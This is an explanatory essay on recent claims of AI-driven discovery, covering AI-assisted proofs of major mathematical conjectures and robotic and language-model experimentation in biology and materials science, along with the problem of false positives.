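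An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, found the arguments. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per solution. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, took the $2,000 to be the cost of each solution. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

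People then used the same model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model translated each one into Lean. Bloom, who had strongly criticized OpenAI's October 2025 announcement, called these results "big news" and rated them above the unit distance result, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that the company's public model, Claude Fable, reproduced roughly half of the ten results within 24 hours. The model had a generic prompt, no internet access and no human help, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. If so, those results did not depend on one company's model or on a clever prompt. But this was a rival's informal test, and a fair comparison would require testing both models under the same published conditions.

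### Claude and the zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and the inputs where it equals zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are spaced. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros except those at the negative even integers lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of them do. In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this proven minimum to 67.2 percent.

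Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

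Claude found that combining two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000 gave the better bound, though it did not prove the hypothesis. Its subagents downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new. Two Anthropic mathematicians and two outside experts examined the proof, and Claude and another Anthropic employee wrote a version of it in Lean.

James Maynard, a leading number theorist, told Scientific American that no such approach could prove the hypothesis itself. Even a figure of 100 percent would allow exceptions, provided they made up a vanishing share of the infinitely many zeros. But the result was useful to other mathematicians. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed it by a more intuitive method and then proved a further result about the primes, according to Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*.

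### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September an OpenAI system proved that it does not always stay smooth. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth external force, can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time.

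This proof took far more computation than the earlier results. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. They used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as Claude had used on the zeta function. The proof took 88 hours and the Lean version another 17.

OpenAI's researchers steered the search. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the new proof. Later they collected the best insights from each group and passed them to the others.

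OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour, which it later traced to work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University on a related problem. The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely and the proofs differ significantly. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes in November.

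### The October release

On October 6 OpenAI published several hundred results from an internal model, along with the number of problems it had attempted. That makes the release the best evidence so far on how often a model succeeds.

Reports differ on the number of results. OpenAI counts 372 results that each resolve an open problem or make substantial progress on one, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The company published 722 manuscripts about them, which means that many of the problems have more than one manuscript. Quanta Magazine reports 377 results and Williams reports 706, which is closer to the number of manuscripts.

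Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed the release four days later. The percentages in the last column follow from their figures:

| | Number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Results reported | 372 | 9.3% |
| Results OpenAI called full solutions | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Results that solve special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |
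| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The model therefore fully solved about one problem in 17. An earlier DeepMind agent had resolved about one in 39 on a list of Erdős problems, but the lists differ too much for a close comparison. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45 percent success rate from a previous OpenAI announcement. Success rates depend heavily on the choice of problems and the amount of computation allowed.

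Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that that much computation would cost between $100 and $1,000.

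That average covers only the successes. If each failure cost as much as a success, a full solution would have cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, including failed attempts. The true figure could be higher, because failed attempts may run longer. Even so, a university department could afford it, and the cost of computing is no longer a good reason to doubt that models can make discoveries in mathematics.

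Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples to other people's conjectures, and most of the rest are general proofs.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10 it had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These 17 are about 2 percent of the manuscripts, but they include only errors found in the first four days. Human readers still had to check the 58 percent of results without a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of the others matched the original problems.

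Mistakes could also spread from one paper to another. One manuscript settles whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been independently confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

The most celebrated result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that the important zeros of the zeta function have real parts between 0 and 1. Within that strip, they could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge, which gets narrower farther up the strip. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

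The position of the zeros limits how much the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value. Ignoring smaller factors, the new limit is about x^(7/8), while the full Riemann hypothesis would give about x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, these limits are 10^14 and 10^8. The new bound is much weaker, but Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from it. The proof is 199 pages long and has a Lean version. It was an exception to the single-prompt method, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation.

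The release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles made of many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard, and so almost certainly infeasible for large puzzles, to tell puzzles where you can satisfy nearly all the rules from ones where you can satisfy hardly any. The proof implies that for many practical optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can improve on the standard approximations unless P equals NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), and it has a Lean version too.

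### Matrix multiplication

Computers multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) for tasks ranging from graphics to training language models. With the method taught in school, doubling the width and height of two square matrices multiplies the work by 2³, or 8. By 2026 mathematicians had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

In October, OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying matrices that lowered the exponent to 9/4, and outside researchers have since proved the result again. In November its model proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). With the best possible method, doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8. AlphaEvolve's 2025 record saved one multiplication for matrices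 of a single size, while the two new results settle how the work grows for all large sizes. A search for better constructions could not have settled this alone, because it cannot show that no better one exists.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the conjecture to a family of related functions. He released the proof as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper.

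The strategy came from function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers and mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis. A proof by Sergei Stepanov uses a function that equals zero many times over at the same point, a property called multiplicity. You can detect multiplicity by differentiating a polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so the method did not seem to carry over.

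Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge had them both try to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy setting", then guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

In one example he gives, they considered imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X links, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this proposal to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

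His timeline starts on October 6, when OpenAI announced a result, and ends on November 16. Mowshowitz reports that just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035.

Within a day, the Lean community had confirmed the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted the wording.
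2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found that they match exactly.
4. **Every step is valid.** Several proof checkers accepted the file, including Lean's own kernel and programs that other people had written in different languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

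The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six checkers accepted the shorter version.

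These checks leave no reasonable doubt that the proof is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute still has to complete its own assessment before it awards the prize, and mathematicians have only begun to work out why the proof works. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he believed the result but did not yet understand it (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

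Alessandro Maria Masullo may have a second proof. He wrote a draft of more than 900 pages without using AI. Other mathematicians are still checking the draft, which he had shared with some of them months before Alpöge's announcement.

### Were the ideas new?

Most experts who have studied these proofs describe them as new combinations of existing ideas. The unit distance construction joined geometry to algebraic number theory, and Claude's bound on the zeta zeros combined ideas from published papers. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques contributed to the quasi-Riemann proof, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Leech and colleagues quote a blunter assessment of its originality, "nothing much", and report that, according to the paper, the proof's contribution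 is to make two existing methods compatible.

The proof surprised mathematicians, who had long expected such a result to need new concepts. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Experts already knew the ideas in the proof, and some had invented them, but they had misjudged what could be proved with them.

That weakens the argument that models will fail at the hardest problems because they can only recombine. Even if they can only recombine, people are evidently poor at predicting which problems recombination can solve. In March, Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and Alpöge's description of his proof fits the second.

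Some of the results may do more than combine existing ideas. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof contains a completely new construction. Alpöge says one of the two ideas behind the Riemann proof was "new and shocking", although it is unclear from his note how much of that idea came from Claude.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, doubts that the Riemann proof is very innovative. He points out that it fills 250,000 pages and that nobody has drawn general lessons from it. He wrote this two days after the release, which was too early to expect such lessons, and the much shorter version of the proof appeared three days later. Williams thinks the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to judge yet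 whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

The quasi-Riemann proof still passes the test of origin, because its decisive step was the connection between the methods, which nobody had made.

### How much did people contribute?

The human share of the work varied enormously:

| Result | What people did during the search |
|---|---|
| Most October results | Gave one prompt to one agent |
| July conjecture | Wrote a detailed prompt for up to 64 agents |
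| Zeros of the zeta function | Set the task, asked for a second attempt and sent encouragement |
| First Proof | Suggested strategies to retry, passed on expert comments and chose the best attempts |
| Navier–Stokes | Moved agents between problems and shared insights among groups |
| Riemann hypothesis | Chose the setting and strategy, and worked with Claude throughout |

Marcus argues that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own, because it needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. Alpöge's account supports the claim that his guidance mattered, since he picked the toy setting and recognised which real problem resembled it. But a single success with guidance doesn't show what would have happened without it, and nobody has reported a controlled comparison.

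The pattern in the table could equally mean that harder problems need more guidance or that companies take more trouble over famous problems. OpenAI stepped in during the Navier–Stokes search because it wanted an answer quickly and had thousands of agents to direct, so we can't tell from this case whether the agents would have succeeded alone with more time.

The October results are much better evidence of what models can do without direction during a search, because nobody supplied a strategy along the way and there were hundreds of successes rather than one. People still chose the problems and decided what to publish. The zeta result is almost as informative, because the person who typed "believe in yourself" didn't know the subject and so can't have passed on a mathematical idea. The encouragement does seem to have helped, though. Anthropic suggests that Claude underestimated its chances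 because it had learned from its training that open problems are hard and AI models are limited.

### What the published record leaves out

OpenAI's September effort shows how much failed work can lie behind one announced success. The company set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others, using about 300 billion output tokens. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion. The other 170 billion produced the result about fluids without viscosity, but no solution to another Millennium problem. For the ten results in August, OpenAI gave only the cost of the successful searches. The October release was more informative because it gave a total for 4,000 problems, but outsiders can't tell from that total which kinds of problem the model failed on.

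The problems are also not a random sample of mathematics, because a developer who wants a clear success will choose questions with precise statements and answers that people or computers can check. Marcus makes a similar point about science as a whole, noting that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and unlimited practice problems, whereas cancer research does not. Even within mathematics, a large part of the work involves tasks other than settling famous conjectures, such as finding good definitions or deciding which questions to ask. A model's success rate on 4,000 open problems is weak evidence of its ability to do these things.

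Missing prompts make it harder to judge the human contribution. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the October results came with the prompts used, and only those ten had a summary of the model's attempts. A prompt can contain important hints. Telling AlphaEvolve what size of answer was possible transformed its results, and a prompt that asks for a disproof rather than a proof gives the model half of the answer, that the statement is false. OpenAI says that one prompt was enough for most of its October results. Outsiders can check the proofs, but for all except ten of the results they have to rely on the company's account of the prompt.

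## Does trial and error also work when the test is a laboratory experiment?

Trial and error also works with laboratory experiments, as it did before language models existed, but each attempt takes more time and resources than checking a proof in Lean, and each success needs more checking. Lean gives the same result for a proof every time, and rechecking it is quick. A laboratory experiment can take days or months, uses up materials and may give a different result when someone repeats it. It can also give a positive result for a wrong hypothesis.

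In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) points out one advantage of experiments: the physical world doesn't change its behaviour to mislead scientists, though measurements may be noisy and theories incomplete.

### The robot scientist Adam

King led the team that built Adam, a laboratory robot for studying baker's yeast. Adam, whose results were published in 2009, was the first machine to discover something through its own cycle of hypotheses and physical experiments.

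Biologists knew that yeast contains certain enzymes but didn't know which genes code for them. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how Adam looked for those genes:

1. It listed the enzymes in its computer model of yeast metabolism that had no known gene.
2. For each enzyme, it looked up the genes that code for it in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis.
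3. It used the model to predict which nutrients would affect the growth of a yeast strain without that gene.
4. It grew the strain with and without those nutrients, grew normal yeast in the same two ways for comparison, and measured how cloudy each sample became, since more cells make a sample cloudier.

Statistical software then tested whether the differences confirmed the hypothesis. Adam could set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days.

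Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. People checked three of the 12 with manual experiments, and a literature search found supporting evidence for another six. Those six are therefore more likely to be correct, but they may also be less novel.

Adam also reached a wrong conclusion about one of the 20. It predicted that a gene codes for the enzyme glutaminase, and tests with 11 nutrients supported this. However, the gene codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same pattern of growth. Adam could not consider that explanation because its model left out this kind of regulation. The gene may still have both functions.

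Adam used no language model. It generated its hypotheses from gene databases by a fixed procedure, so every hypothesis was that a certain gene codes for a certain enzyme. People chose the question and built the model of metabolism, but during the experiments they only had to maintain the equipment and supply yeast and materials.

Adam's designers also wanted it to economise on experiments. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* reports that, in work on one metabolic pathway, Adam chose tests to minimise the total cost of identifying the genes. Later automated laboratories use statistical methods to economise in a similar way. One described in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* optimised an enzyme test after trying only 7 percent of the possible combinations of conditions. A closed loop of experiments therefore does not need a language model, but a language model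 can add a much wider range of hypotheses.

### How false positives pile up

One wrong conclusion in 20 is tolerable, but a search through millions of candidates can produce far more false results than real ones. NOVA's guarantee of finding every valid result assumes a verifier that never makes this mistake, but Avestimehr and colleagues also work out what happens when it sometimes does. When discoveries are rare, the number of false results accepted for each new real one is about

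(δ × U) / (r × M)

U is the share of candidates that are invalid, and δ is the chance that an invalid candidate passes the test. M is the share of candidates that are valid and new, and r is the chance that one of those passes the test.

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a real discovery, half of all candidates are invalid, and the rest repeat what is already known. The test passes every real discovery and rejects 99.9 percent of invalid candidates. A million candidates then include 100 real discoveries, all of which pass, and 500,000 invalid candidates, of which 500 pass. The search therefore accepts five false results for each real one.

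This gets worse as the search goes on, because the easy discoveries come first. Each one moves from "new" to "already known", so M shrinks, while the model may go on producing invalid candidates at the same rate. With the other numbers unchanged, the figures are:

| Share of candidates that are real discoveries | False results per real one | Error rate needed for one false result per real one |
|---|---|---|
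| 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 1 in 50,000 |

A test that is good enough at the start of a project can therefore become useless later, without any change in the test.

Testing every success again can remove most false results if the two tests' errors are independent. If each test passes one invalid candidate in 1,000, only one in a million will pass both, and the search in the example would accept one false result for every 200 real ones. But errors often have a common cause. Adam's tests with 11 nutrients all supported the same wrong conclusion. The flaw was in the model that Adam used to interpret them, so a different kind of test would have helped more than a twelfth nutrient.

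Accepting a false result does more harm than rejecting a valid candidate. The false result stays in the archive, where retraining can reinforce it, while the search can propose a rejected candidate again.

Avestimehr and colleagues add that when testing takes far more resources than generating candidates, the number of tests that can be run limits the rate of discovery. This is usually the case in a laboratory. One of Adam's experiments took four days, and a language model can write thousands of hypotheses in that time.

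### Designing proteins

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so drug researchers often design small proteins that bind to a chosen target. False positives are less of a problem here than in the example, because a fairly large share of the candidates work.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how the company Onava tested the designs. For the hardest task, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five targets and designed the shapes of small proteins to fit them. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing.

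| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The last two tasks were easier because the model was redesigning existing molecules.

The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing proteins, reported a success rate of 19 percent. The choice of targets may explain part of the gap between 19 and 10.9 percent, because the figures come from separate experiments. Specialised models had also removed the candidates that looked worst before the laboratory test, so the 10.9 percent is not the success rate of the language model alone.

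A Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), says that 18 of the 35 successful designs bound to one target, an immune signalling protein called IL-17A, and only one bound to another, TrkA. If the test wrongly passed even 1 percent of the designs that don't bind, about three of the 35 would be false positives. The TrkA design most needs a repeat test, because the claim of success on all five targets depends on it.

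Binding is also only the first step towards a drug. Researchers still have to test whether the proteins are stable and safe, bind only to their targets, and have the intended biological effect. The rounds of testing also covered different tasks, so they don't show how well GPT-6.2 would learn from its failed designs.

Anthropic had published a similar test in August, with a different division of labour. Claude itself chose which openly available design programs to install and run (Vonk, 2026, *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*). Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27 percent) bound to their targets, and 14 of 15 targets had at least one successful design. A sixteenth target clumped together and gave no usable measurement. Two of the targets came from design competitions so recent that the training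 data can have contained little about them.

Anthropic's success rate is more than twice OpenAI's, but the two tests had different targets and measured different abilities. GPT-6.2 worked out protein shapes itself, while Claude relied much more on specialised programs for the design work and managed a project that would normally need someone who knows that software.

### Learning from one round to the next

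The clearest case of a language model improving through repeated experiments is the work on cell-free protein production that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026. Cell-free production makes proteins in a test tube with machinery taken from broken-open cells. The yield depends on a mixture of many ingredients, some of them expensive.

GPT-5 proposed mixtures, Ginkgo's robots prepared them and measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. The laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates in six rounds. The test protein cost 40 percent less per gram to produce than in the best earlier result. People loaded materials, looked after the equipment and improved some of the laboratory procedures.

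This problem has the features that suited AlphaEvolve. Every mixture gets a graded score, small changes produce small differences, and robots can test thousands of mixtures in parallel. The team measured the savings on one fluorescent protein, so other proteins may need different mixtures. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the language model, because statistical methods are good at this kind of problem too. Giving a standard statistical optimiser the same number of reactions would show how much the model added.

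### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, proposes hypotheses, and people run the experiments. King describes the system as a group of agents that generate, debate, rank and refine ideas in biomedicine.

The co-scientist's best-known result concerns how bacteria acquire genes. Certain pieces of DNA move between bacteria inside a protein shell, which needs a tail from a bacteria-infecting virus to enter a new cell. José Penadés of Imperial College London wanted to know why the same pieces turn up in so many species. After years of experiments, he and his colleagues had found that the shells can use tails from viruses that infect different species, but they had not published this. They put the question to the co-scientist, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

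New Scientist then reported that much of the answer was already in print. In 2023 the same group had published a paper showing that these pieces of DNA spread by taking tails from viruses, and the co-scientist had received that paper along with the question. Penadés replied that the published information was scattered and that the system had put it together.

The step from "they steal tails from viruses" to "they steal tails from the viruses of other species" is short, and the prompt contained the starting point. But the system still had to choose that step over the alternatives, and it ranked that step first. This was a rediscovery by the definitions used for mathematics, because the team already knew the answer. The experiments had also finished before the model was asked anything, so the case is evidence that the model can make a good guess, but little evidence about trial and error.

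In a second case, which did involve new experiments, Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested five drugs for liver scarring on lab-grown liver tissue. The co-scientist had suggested three of them and Peltz had chosen the other two. Two of the co-scientist's drugs reduced scarring, and neither of Peltz's did. The comparison with an expert is useful, but five drugs are far too few to show whether Peltz or the co-scientist chooses better. Critics also pointed out that researchers already knew that drugs of this kind act against scarring.

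### Robin

In May 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse announced that its system Robin had proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's agents read the literature and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris. People tested a first group of drugs on cultured cells. Robin then analysed the data, proposed an experiment on gene activity and suggested a second group of drugs. One of these, ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, made the cells clear more debris.

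The results of the first round shaped Robin's proposals for the second, so this was a short cycle of trial and error, with people doing all the laboratory work. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, observe that in this and similar cases people also specified the problem and the criteria for success. The test was only a proxy for the real goal of improving patients' sight. A drug that helps cultured cells clear debris may not improve sight at all, and only clinical trials can show whether it does.

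### The dispute over the A-Lab

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, prompted an instructive argument about false positives. In November 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Computer calculations had predicted the compounds would be stable. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients, robots mixed and heated them, and another program identified each product from the way it scattered X-rays. When a recipe failed, the system tried another.

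Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The main problem was disorder, which means that two metals share the same positions in a crystal at random. Many compounds are disordered, but the calculations had given each metal its own fixed positions, so an ordered version of a known compound looked like a new one. The critics thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

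Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could have analysed the X-ray data more carefully. But he maintained that the laboratory had made predicted compounds without human help, as it was built to do.

That defence is reasonable as a claim about automation, but it doesn't support the claim of 41 new compounds. The error is the same kind as Adam's. The measurements may have been fine, but the software interpreting them worked from a list of possibilities that left out the right one. Repeating the X-ray measurements would have given the same wrong answer.

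Untested predictions are weaker still. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposed 2.2 million crystal structures. By the time GNoME was published, other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. Bisht and colleagues cite a review in which Cheetham and Seshadri asked whether the proposed structures were new, useful and possible to make with current technology. The overwhelming majority failed at least one of these tests. GNoME is not a language model, and neither is most of the A-Lab's software, but a language model's proposals would have to pass the same tests.

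### Inferring a hidden rule

Someone who runs experiments also has to decide what to test next and what the results mean. Researchers can study these skills at little expense by replacing the real experiment with a computer program whose rule they know.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, did this mainly with GPT-4o, now a very old model. There were three kinds of hidden rule:

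- **Programs** that turn a list of numbers into a single number.
- **Artificial languages**, such as one in which every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.
- **An equation** from economics for how much someone values a collection of goods.

The researchers compared GPT-4o with Bayesian inference, which gives each possible rule a probability and updates the probabilities after every observation. Exact Bayesian inference makes the best possible use of the data if the right rule is among the possibilities.

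In one condition, GPT-4o received randomly chosen examples. At first it did better than the Bayesian method on the programs and the languages, perhaps because it already had information about which rules people tend to invent. But its performance peaked at about 10 examples, while the Bayesian method kept improving up to 100.

In another condition, GPT-4o saw 10 examples and then chose up to 50 tests. This time it improved steadily on all three kinds of rule. However, the Bayesian method did not always benefit when the researchers gave it the same tests, so the tests GPT-4o chose were not consistently better data.

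To find out where the improvement came from, they gave GPT-4o the finished list of tests and results in a fresh session. It did worse than when it had chosen the tests itself, so it had gained something from forming a guess, testing it and revising it. The fresh session also lacked the analysis GPT-4o had written along the way, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing tests from the benefit of writing down the reasoning. Either way, a laboratory may lose some of the improvement if one model designs the experiments and another sees only the data.

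The researchers also had experts read 20 of the worst failures for each kind of rule. GPT-4o had invented an overcomplicated rule in 17 of the 20 failures with programs, and had neglected some of the data in 16 of the 20 with the equation.

### Do newer models revise their beliefs?

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) found related problems in newer models, though it did not repeat the comparison with Bayesian inference. It used simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In one, gravity follows an altered formula, and the model can set two masses and the distance between them and read off the force. In another, the model has to find the law that governs the speed of an enzyme reaction.

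They classified the failures of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. It most often failed on the physics problems by making a claim that its data didn't support, and on the enzyme problems by considering too few hypotheses. In about a quarter of the failures on each set of problems, the model noticed evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

Yu and colleagues then added software that records every hypothesis and labels each experiment as supporting it, conflicting with it or neutral. The model proposes four new hypotheses at a time, uses the record to pick one, and reviews the whole record before submitting an answer. With the same number of experiments, accuracy was up to 21 percent higher on the enzyme problems and up to 20 percent higher on the physics problems than with the best alternative method. The software helped all three models they tried.

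The models could therefore reason better than they did without help. None of the three was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the best systems probably fail less often.

Simulations are also easier than laboratories because the hidden law is always something a model can write down as a formula or program, and because the instruments work. A real experiment can go wrong because of a contaminated sample or a mislabelled bottle, and then the right response to a surprising result is to distrust it.

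### What published papers leave out

That kind of judgement is central to Bisht and colleagues' case against autonomous AI scientists. They accept that language models are useful collaborators and that fast proof checkers make mathematics different. But they argue that current agents are not built to do natural science alone, partly because of what the models learn from, how little experimental feedback they get, and the fact that people still choose the problems.

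Published papers leave out two kinds of knowledge. One is tacit knowledge, which Polanyi thought guides discovery. Bisht and colleagues use the search for better solid battery materials as their example. Experienced researchers know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products and which impressive measurements are due only to the shape of the sample, but they rarely write this down. The other is knowledge of failure. Several groups may try a material and give up on it without publishing the result, so even a model given every published paper would have no record of their attempts.

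There is good evidence that records of failure are valuable. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model beat experienced chemists at predicting which conditions would produce new compounds of a certain type. The study also suggests that the lack of published failures can be remedied, because a fairly simple model could learn from the failures once someone had collected them.

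Bisht and colleagues argue that experimental results should change the theory behind the predictions as well as the list of candidates, and that current agents have no way to revise the theory. If a battery material conducts much worse than a simulation predicted, a system built only to maximize a score will discard the material, while a scientist might ask whether the simulation had the wrong mechanism.

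That claim is too strong for machines in general, since Adam used its results to update its model of yeast metabolism. It is closer to true of the language-model cases. GPT-5 used the results of its experiments on cell-free production to choose its next mixtures, but the goal was a cheaper mixture rather than a better theory of why some mixtures work.

Bisht and colleagues also consider the reply that larger models and better supporting software will solve the problem. They answer that a model can't learn from more published successes what it would have learned from the failures, and they cite an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs. Agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the runs and revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26 percent of cases. The choice of model accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, and the supporting software for 1.5 percent.

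These figures support only part of their answer. If the model matters so much more than the software, better models should help a great deal, and the later experiments by Yu and colleagues show that software designed specifically to track evidence can help too. The point about missing knowledge still holds, because a model can't learn of a failed experiment that nobody recorded just by reasoning carefully.

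Another reply is that human scientists are also biased and stubborn. Bisht and colleagues respond that science corrects individual mistakes through replication and criticism, and that different language models reason too similarly to correct one another this way. The A-Lab dispute is an example of scientists correcting one another, since outside chemists found the problem by examining the published data.

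Human judgement can also help while research is under way. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a scientist choose or rewrite the hypothesis before each round of work. The system predicted how mutations affect proteins better with an expert's guidance than on its own, and only one of 106 existing methods beat the guided version. Without guidance, it still classified variable stars more accurately (86.2 percent) than a model based on expert-designed features (83.6 percent). Both tasks involved analysing existing data, so neither used an expert's knowledge of laboratory work.

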